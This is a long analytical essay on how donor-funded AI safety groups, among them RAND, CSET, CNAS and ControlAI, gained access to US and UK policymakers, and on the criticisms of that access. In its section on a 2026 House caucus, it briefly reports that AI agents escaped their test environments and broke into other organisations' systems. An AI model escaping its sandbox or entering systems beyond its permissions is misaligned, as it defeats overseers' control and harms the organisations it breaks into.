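Section 4 mattered most to people worried about catastrophic risk. It required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models, which the order called "dual-use foundation models", to report to the government on their training plans, their protections against model theft and their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, probably more than any model then on the market had used. The section also directed NIST, which later housed the US AI Safety Institute, to write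 guidance on safety and testing.

Most of the order dealt with issues other than the network's main worry, including fraud, discrimination, workers' rights and competition. The administration followed it with a directive that federal agencies must show their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them.

The fullest attack on RAND's role in the order is a letter that Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to Matheny in September 2024. Cruz cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff, including the author of the licensing proposal, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

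That official also wrote the licensing proposal. The overlap could mean that the White House took up ideas it heard in public, or that the ideas were common by then. If drafting had already begun, the senators were hearing recommendations from someone who was helping to write them into the order, and they had no way of knowing it. Senator Mitt Romney, at least, was persuaded, saying the witnesses' testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

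Parts of Cruz's letter are unreliable. It wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it presented the order as a scheme for censoring speech. The claim that RAND helped draft the order rests on Politico's reporting, and RAND disputes the size of its role more than its involvement. A RAND spokesperson said at the time that it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in writing the order, although RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis".

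Matheny had a reason to make RAND's work sound important to his staff, and RAND's press office had a reason to play it down once senators were angry. The drafts could show how important the work was, but the public has not seen them.

Even if RAND played a large role in the drafting, the White House's concerns may not have come from RAND. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI risk "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles." Beall was then running Gladstone AI, which offered AI testing and education to governments and companies and had taken no philanthropic money.

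The order does well on authorisation, since President Biden signed it and, according to RAND, officials had asked for the help. But disclosure was poor, because the White House had not named its outside contributors when Politico reported on the drafting about six weeks after the signing. Companies and critics also had no formal chance to comment on section 4 before the order was signed.

However, a president can easily undo a decision that a predecessor made alone. In April 2024, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider a more permanent law. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Trump rescinded the order almost as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. The duty to report on large models had lasted less than 15 months. His administration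 said the order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies (Fortune, 2025).

### The House Science Committee's letter

In December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to ask how its new AI Safety Institute would choose the outside researchers it funded and whether it would hold them to ordinary scientific standards. A possible research partnership between NIST and RAND prompted the letter. VentureBeat cited Congress's concern about the partnership as one reason to look harder at effective altruism's influence on AI policy.

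RAND had helped to inform an order that gave NIST new work. Under the partnership, it might have received public money to do some of that work while a private donor with strong views on the subject was paying for related research at RAND. Government contractors often advise on programmes that later employ them, which is why agencies normally open such awards to competition. The committee was asking for that routine protection. Its members did not object in principle to research on AI safety, and some wanted more of it.

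RAND's staff did not all share the network's ideas. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement, which wants to speed AI up, was "particularly helpful" to policy. He thought RAND's mix of disciplines would stop anyone who tried to push an ideological agenda. His dissent alone doesn't prove that, but an institute under the network's control would probably have discouraged him from talking to reporters.

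### Georgetown and the Center for a New American Security

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more heavily than RAND did. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which made up almost all its funding. Its spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms.

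CSET staff also joined the White House. While serving there, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which governs staff exchanges, to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Semafor later called Buchanan one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), published about five years after Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, drew on records released under the Freedom of Information Act.

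Those records weaken the charge that a donor bought the appointment. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that the Trump administration used the same law to hire AI experts.

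The Examiner stressed that Moskovitz, the main donor behind CSET, had invested in Anthropic, which supports export controls. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer came years after the decisions in question, but it removes the most direct financial motive from any future decisions.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, received several Open Philanthropy grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. A 2020 grant specifically funded the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. A CNAS spokesperson said the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources if the purpose fits its mission. Matsakis, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that CNAS was coordinating with the Institute for AI Policy and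 Strategy, a newer group also supported by Open Philanthropy money. Neither organisation replied to her.

All three think tanks said, in essence, that donors do not control their conclusions, and there is no evidence otherwise. But donors can still affect what officials hear by choosing which topics to fund. Suppose a funder pays for ten studies of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody pays for studies of the software that decides welfare claims. All ten studies could be honest and rigorous, and a congressional aide would still receive ten briefings on weapons and none on welfare.

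Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, worried that Congress might adopt a policy without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind it. "It's all kind of hidden," he told Politico. Open Philanthropy did publish many of its grants, but an aide reading a CNAS paper would have had to think to look them up.

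### The Senate's closed forums

Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, where outsiders briefed senators as a group. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first, as did Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji, a prominent critic of the network's priorities, also attended.

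Schumer closed the forums to journalists and the public because he thought senators and guests would speak more freely than they do at televised hearings, where members often use their few minutes to perform. Hawley stayed away from the first one and complained that the Senate was asking the biggest companies for advice and shutting the public out.

The forums gave more equal access than most private briefings. A union leader and a critic such as Raji sat with the chief executives and addressed the same senators. They were still a small part of a guest list full of company heads, and attending one session gives less access than having a fellow in a senator's office.

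Critics of the network organised briefings too. Politico reported that in late September 2023 several civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held one on Capitol Hill, attended by Senator Cory Booker, about the threat that existing AI systems pose to civil rights. Both sides therefore had private access, but Raji objected that the network's groups were far better organised and funded than her allies.

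### ControlAI's list of names

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its British staff email members of Parliament, most of whom they have no connection with, explain the risk of human extinction to them in private meetings, and ask each one to sign a public statement.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the group's own account, describes the purpose as building "common knowledge". For example, 20 MPs might each think superintelligence is dangerous but stay quiet because they expect their colleagues to laugh. Each sees the other 19 staying quiet and concludes that the worry is eccentric. Once a few names appear on a public list, the rest learn that some of their colleagues share their concern.

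ControlAI gave 126 of its first 140 briefings to parliamentarians and the other 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the parliamentarians, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Two people from ControlAI usually attended. In Washington, by contrast, RAND's proposal went to aides.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The signatures came from more than 160 meetings, one of them with the prime minister's office. Up to about three-quarters of the meetings therefore produced a signature, a remarkable rate for meetings arranged by cold email. The rate probably overstates somewhat how persuasive the argument is, because an MP who accepts a stranger's invitation to discuss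 human extinction is more likely than most to take the subject seriously.

The *Campaign Statement* is also milder than ControlAI's aims. It describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. An MP could sign it simply to hold ministers to that promise. Its supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. ControlAI later moved its conversations on to banning superintelligence, so signing the statement doesn't imply support for a ban.

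The meetings have led to visible activity:

- ControlAI (2026) credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Two of its own staff testified in Canada, as did David Krueger, who had helped to plan the British taskforce's research.
- ControlAI advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it.
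- With parliamentary lawyers, the group wrote a complete AI bill, presented it to Downing Street and invited MPs to introduce it.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government refused, saying that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had argued for such a ban in its meetings, so it probably had some influence, but this doesn't show that the group wrote the bill or gathered the signatures. By then, American lawmakers also had a similar bill (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

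ControlAI was growing abroad as well. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 US congressional offices.

The published list improves disclosure because voters can see that their MP took a position, ask why, and vote accordingly. Nobody could do that with the 40 aides who received RAND's proposal. But the list leaves out the lawmakers who listened and declined, and nobody outside the meetings knows exactly what ControlAI said. An MP who heard only ControlAI's side before signing might also be embarrassed to withdraw a name and photograph from the campaign's website after hearing the other side.

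### The House caucus of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 a group of House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of lawmakers with a shared interest in the subject. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. The co-chairs are George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a Republican who plans to recruit an AI fellow to his staff.

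Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that the founders cited two reasons for starting the caucus. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had later warned that its own models had also escaped tests and entered other organisations' systems. The founders plan to bring together AI developers, independent experts and government officials to brief members, respond quickly to new incidents, and help lawmakers who don't sit on the relevant committees take part in debates.

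In 1995 the House abolished the organisations that supplied caucuses with dedicated staff, so this caucus will need outside help. That gives an opening to the network, which has trained many of the independent experts on loss of control, and to the AI companies, because only they know in detail how their agents escaped. The founders haven't said who will choose the speakers or whether members will hear from people who think present harms deserve more attention. Those choices will probably affect what the caucus proposes more than any single speaker will.

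### Unfinished drafts, secrets and candour

RAND gave the usual reason for keeping a draft private, that the author may still find mistakes in it. That is a good reason to show a paper to a few colleagues first, but a weak one for withholding a proposal that has reached about 40 congressional staff, because by then the author is using it to persuade people who write laws. A note at the top marking it as a draft would have dealt with the risk of misquotation. The reason applies better to the White House, because companies might have acted on half-written clauses if the order had leaked in August. That danger ended when Biden signed the order, and the White House could have named its outside helpers then.

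Security justifies secrecy in some of RAND's other work. If the government announced which chips it was about to restrict, Chinese buyers would stockpile them before the rule took effect. Biosecurity researchers likewise shouldn't publish the steps by which a model might help someone make a pathogen. These reasons don't apply to the design of a licensing system, because the companies affected need to see the rules to comply with them. Even on sensitive subjects, a lot can be public. RAND, for example, published a report on how to protect the weights of AI models, the files a thief would need to copy one.

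The argument that privacy encourages candour is strongest when somebody has something embarrassing to admit. An engineer explaining to the new caucus how a company's agent got out of its test environment will say more if no reporter is listening, and a member who doesn't know what a sandbox is can ask. The argument was weaker for the Insight Forums, where many of the guests were executives who often give their opinions on AI in public. ControlAI's meetings fall in between, because a lawmaker may want to ask naive questions about extinction before taking a position on it.

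Keeping a discussion private can help people speak candidly, but it doesn't require hiding who attended or who pays them. The caucus could publish the names and main funders of its speakers after each session without revealing what was said, and the aide who received RAND's proposal could have been told about Open Philanthropy's gift, which the funder itself dated to the same month.

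## What critics say the access is used for

Critics also object to what the network does with its access. They argue that it pushes the harms AI already causes off the agenda, protects the largest AI companies from competition, and brings an ideology into government under neutral labels such as "safety". Publishing the names and funders of everyone who briefs officials would show who had access, but it would not address these objections.

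### Present harms and a crowded agenda

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who attended the first Insight Forum, gave the best-known version of the first charge in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. She thought the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from problems that existing systems cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and lead to "solutions or policies that are fundamentally inappropriate". Licensing only the largest models, for example, would not help a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's cheap screening software.

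Suresh Venkatasubramanian was more worried about time. He told Politico that Congress pays attention to a technology briefly and then moves on. "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. His argument works if Congress has a roughly fixed amount of time for AI and would otherwise spend it on present harms. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Analysts can do both because a think tank with more money can hire more of them, but more money doesn't give Congress more floor time.

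In 2023, critics often charged that talk of a future AI doomsday distracted from the risks AI already poses. *Nature* published an editorial that year urging people to stop such talk, according to *Big bang, low bar*. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) applies the argument to spending by imagining a country that ignores its aviation engineers and spends nearly all its drone safety budget on people who fear that superintelligent dogs will learn to fly drones. The comparison holds only if losing control of AI is about as unlikely as dogs learning to fly drones. That became harder to assume in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company, although such an escape is still far from human extinction.

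*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each of them. In one version of the argument, warnings about extinction make AI look powerful, which attracts hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment by itself, and that the investment may then have made people more worried about extinction, rather than the other way round.

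### Testing the claim on the public

The best evidence about public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest American.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

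The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
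| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. The strongest evidence for the critics is a 0.42-point drop in that concern in the second study, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger and asked each participant to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Participants in that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

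In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured reactions to a few minutes of reading and let participants rate every harm highly, so they did not test the choice a committee chair faces when there is time for only one hearing.

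*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

When legislators spend more time on catastrophic risk, the effect on their work on present harms depends on what they spend less time on. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, including four on AI, all about present harms. A think tank then persuades the chair to hold three hearings on catastrophic risk. If these replace three of the AI hearings, only one hearing on present harms remains. If they replace three hearings on broadband, all four hearings on present harms remain and the total on AI rises to seven. Privately paid fellows could make either outcome more likely, because they add hours of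 staff work on AI but cannot add hearing dates.

The record since 2023 is mixed. Congress kept paying attention after one attempt, though Venkatasubramanian had feared it would not, and Biden's executive order covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. But escaped AI agents, not biased software, prompted the new House caucus. The British government also closed its board on everyday algorithms just as it set up one on advanced AI, though the network probably didn't cause the closure.

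Warnings about extinction do not seem to make the public indifferent to present harms. The claim about legislators remains plausible but poorly tested. Counting hearings, bills and staff hours on each kind of harm before and after 2023 would be more informative than another survey of the public.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Raji also complained that the policy the network favoured would help companies to which it had ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Politico also found that in 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

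The ties to Anthropic were closer. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and at the time its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2023 Jason Matheny joined the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board, while he was running RAND and recommending licences for AI developers. RAND said it had reviewed the seat for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in it. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the same of Muehlhauser.

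Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists three people Anthropic hired from the Biden administration's AI staff, including Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser on AI. It notes that the company also employs Republican-aligned policy staff.

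Some of the sharpest complaints come from inside the effective altruism movement. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's forum, lists many more links between the company and the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he was advising Open Philanthropy while he lived with Karnofsky. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of Anthropic's trustees. The post objects that Anthropic's leaders are not candid about the connection, which they tend to play down. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*), and her brother also says he is not a member.

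Until now, philanthropists have mostly put money into AI companies, but much larger sums may soon flow the other way. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimates that well over $100 billion of pledged shares would become available for philanthropy if the leading AI companies went public above their latest valuations. The philosopher Émile Torres, once part of the movement's circles and now a fierce opponent, warns of the same shift in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

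Nobody knows how much of that money would go to AI policy, since donors can give it to other causes, such as malaria clinics. But some of the network's future budget would depend on the share price of a company whose regulation the network's members advise on. Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity, but that doesn't remove the link, because the charity has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

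Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson answers a related charge by saying that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. He is probably right about the past, but about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year is for AI.

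### Whom a licence would protect

The ties show that some people in the network could gain from rules that favour these companies, but not whether licensing is such a rule. Raji thought it would entrench the subset of companies that could cope with it. Levine told Politico in reply that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put unique costs on OpenAI and Anthropic. He said this would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence.

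Raji and Levine can both be right, depending on the threshold for needing a licence. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in testing, security and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. If every developer needs a licence, Raji is clearly right. If only developers of very large models need one, the start-up pays nothing and Levine is right, at least while the start-up stays small.

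Licensing becomes a problem for the start-up when it wants to train a model big enough to challenge the leaders. If the training run costs $1 billion, another $20 million will hardly stop it. Waiting a year for the regulator to decide might, because the leaders would keep selling their models in the meantime. A high threshold spares small firms the cost of a licence but may still protect the largest firms from their few serious challengers. Its effect depends largely on how quickly the regulator works and whether it can refuse a licence.

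The companies have not acted as one bloc. Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark took opposite sides on licensing in 2023. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic obtained major changes that softened SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large models, and then declined to endorse it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wants heavy rules to burden its rivals, but Anthropic was still shaping rules it might have to follow.

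David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the capture charge from the right in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

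Sacks was still making the argument in August 2026. By then Dario Amodei and Altman were supporting a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. In a podcast episode that Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarises, Sacks made almost exactly Raji's argument, saying that such a body would in practice be a government agency that approved models before release and would shield the leading firms from competition.

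Sacks, a venture capitalist, has interests of his own. In November 2025 he discussed what the hosts called a "regulatory capture playbook" on a podcast run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). Investors in start-ups would gain from light rules, just as large companies might gain from heavy ones. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, any more than Moskovitz's investment makes the case for licensing wrong.

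The strongest evidence against capture is that few of its expected effects have appeared. Three years after Raji's warning, the United States has no general licensing law, and the Commerce Department has made Anthropic itself seek export licences, which a company that had captured its regulators would probably have avoided.

Export controls on chips are stronger evidence for the critics, because they took effect, Anthropic supports them, and the Washington Examiner traced some of their White House backers to a think tank that Moskovitz funded. But controls that slow Chinese developers help every American AI company, including those outside the network. They also reduce Nvidia's sales and have an obvious security purpose. Anthropic's benefit from the controls therefore doesn't show why the officials acted.

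Some critics go further and treat the warnings themselves as advertising, arguing that a company makes its product sound valuable by calling it dangerous. This theory fits poorly with a statement from July 2026 asking the White House to slow OpenAI and Anthropic down. Pirate Wires reports that more than 1,200 of the companies' employees signed it, although many of them stood to become very rich when the shares went on sale. A cynic could answer that a slowdown for everyone would preserve the current leaders' position, but people who only wanted a higher share price had simpler ways to get one.

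### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks also argues that the network created public fear of AI, and in a November 2025 post on X he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of the technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traces over $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder, and Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "a top down one".

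The concentration of money is well documented, and Coefficient Giving's own figures support it. There is less evidence of an effect on public opinion. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in so many ways, including their news media and recent economic growth, that the gap is very weak evidence of influence by a few American donors.

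Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better answer when he said that most people fear job loss, bias and cheating, not the extinction that the donors talk about. The Zurich experiments support this, since participants worried more about immediate harms even when they had read nothing about extinction, and the headlines changed their view of catastrophic risk only modestly. These results count against both the left's claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget present harms and Sacks's claim that donors' money created the public's fears.

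Sympathisers of the network who want to mobilise the public have reached a similar view. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### The campaign of September 2026

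The Trump administration adopted the argument, at least in its publicity, in September 2026. On 14 September, after Dario Amodei said that AI development might need to be "paced" and chip stocks fell, Trump called AI risk a hoax and complained of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026). The Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, who would soon help to lead the Super Intelligence Force, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner.

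Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked the company's outlook as "defective altruism". Three days after Trump's post, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a Trump political adviser from outside the government wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the family ties between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens and shrimp before families. The shrimp remark refers to some members' interest in animal welfare.

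As Curi and Caputo describe it, the memo deals with what effective altruists believe and whom they marry. That is a weak basis for judging their access to government, because an adviser's beliefs don't show whether the advice is honest or whether someone is secretly paying for it. The memo's one useful point concerns the ties between Anthropic and its philanthropic allies, which Politico had already reported in 2023.

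Defenders have mostly answered criticism of the movement's values. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch it, points out in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that donors following GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. Robinson told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that the ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and another interviewee welcomed the movement's lack of a leader. These are fair replies to the charge that the movement is a cult, but they don't explain who wrote parts of an executive order, and saving lives with some grants doesn't make others more transparent.

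### Left and right

Writers on the left have attacked the movement in the same weeks, often just as harshly. In *The Nation*, Futrelle ridicules the administration's story as a conspiracy theory and suggests that Trump cares mainly about keeping AI stocks high, but calls the movement's excesses far worse than anything Trump alleges. Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (*The New Republic*, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

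*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press, places effective altruism within a "cult of AI" whose believers hope to replace democracy with rule by billionaires. Maréchal borrows the term TESCREAL, which Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined for a bundle of beliefs including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk, whose company sells investors on building superintelligence, whereas much of the AI safety network wants to slow that work or attach conditions to it. Grouping them together captures their shared belief that AI will transform everything but obscures this disagreement, which matters most for policy.

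The two sides start from much the same facts:

| Shared observation | Reading on the right | Reading on the left |
|---|---|---|
| A few rich donors pay for most of the groups | Left-wing billionaires manufacture demand for regulation | Billionaires use philanthropy to justify their wealth and power |
| Network figures have close ties to Anthropic | Anthropic wants rules that hold back start-ups | Companies present themselves as both the danger and the only protection |
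| Members care a great deal about future or distant beings | They put foreigners and animals before Americans | They neglect people whom AI harms today |
| Preferred remedy | Fewer rules and faster development | Rules for systems already in use, and less power for the companies |

Sacks and critics such as Raji propose nearly opposite remedies. Sacks would remove the regulator that the companies might capture, while the others would give regulators different work to do. The two sides therefore can't easily combine against the network, even though some paragraphs in their articles are interchangeable. Some Democrats with money in the industry sound more like Sacks. One donor and tech entrepreneur with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and was just as scornful of its claims about AI safety.

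### How far the influence reaches

An elected president cancelled the order the network's experts had helped to write, rejected a slowdown and chose a task force without any of its people. If the network controlled American AI policy, it could have prevented much of this. Its access depends on the officials who grant it, and it had no way to keep that access when they were replaced. Being close to Anthropic didn't help either. When staff at the company asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it, and one told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

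This doesn't show that the network had no influence under Biden, or that it has none now. The hostility comes mainly from the White House and the Pentagon's leadership. Congress decides for itself whom to consult, and seven Republicans joined the new AI safety caucus two months after the campaign began. Forlini notes that concern about AI seemed to grow during the campaign, so the attacks may have brought the movement's ideas more publicity than its donors had paid for. Horizon says its former fellows now have full-time jobs at places including the Department of War, which posted the slogan against effective altruism.

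## Comparison with other donors, company lobbying and campaign money

Outside bodies paid for staff in government before Horizon did, and Horizon's defenders and critics cite different precedents. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson both cited the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and TechCongress, which place scientists and technologists with lawmakers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian pointed to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and said Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook". Neither side mentioned a New York University centre funded by Michael Bloomberg's foundation, although the centre may be the closest precedent for a donor promoting a cause.

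The practice is older than any of these. The American Political Science Association has run a fellowship on Capitol Hill since 1953.

### Scientists and technologists in Congress

The AAAS, a large general scientific society, sent its first seven fellows to congressional offices in 1973. The fellowship's network now has nearly 4,000 members, according to AAAS's *Program History*. AAAS (2026) put the 2025–26 class at 148 fellows, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Horizon has a much smaller presence on Capitol Hill, where its fellows had worked in a total of 15 offices by November 2025, though AAAS fellows cover every science.

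The sponsors include the AAAS itself, the Moore Foundation and about 30 scientific societies. The societies help choose the fellows as well as fund them. For example, the American Geophysical Union (AGU) selects and pays its own congressional fellow, and AGU's *Review Process* explains that a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience reads the applications and interviews the finalists. Fellows in the same class can therefore be chosen by different committees and paid by different sponsors, and no single sponsor shapes the whole class. The AGU's fellow usually has its name in their job title, so visitors to the office can tell who is paying.

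The societies have interests of their own. Many of their members depend on federal research grants, and a fellow in Congress may well work on research budgets. Tim Stretton's rule that fellows should avoid subjects where their funder has policy interests would restrict many AAAS fellows if applied strictly.

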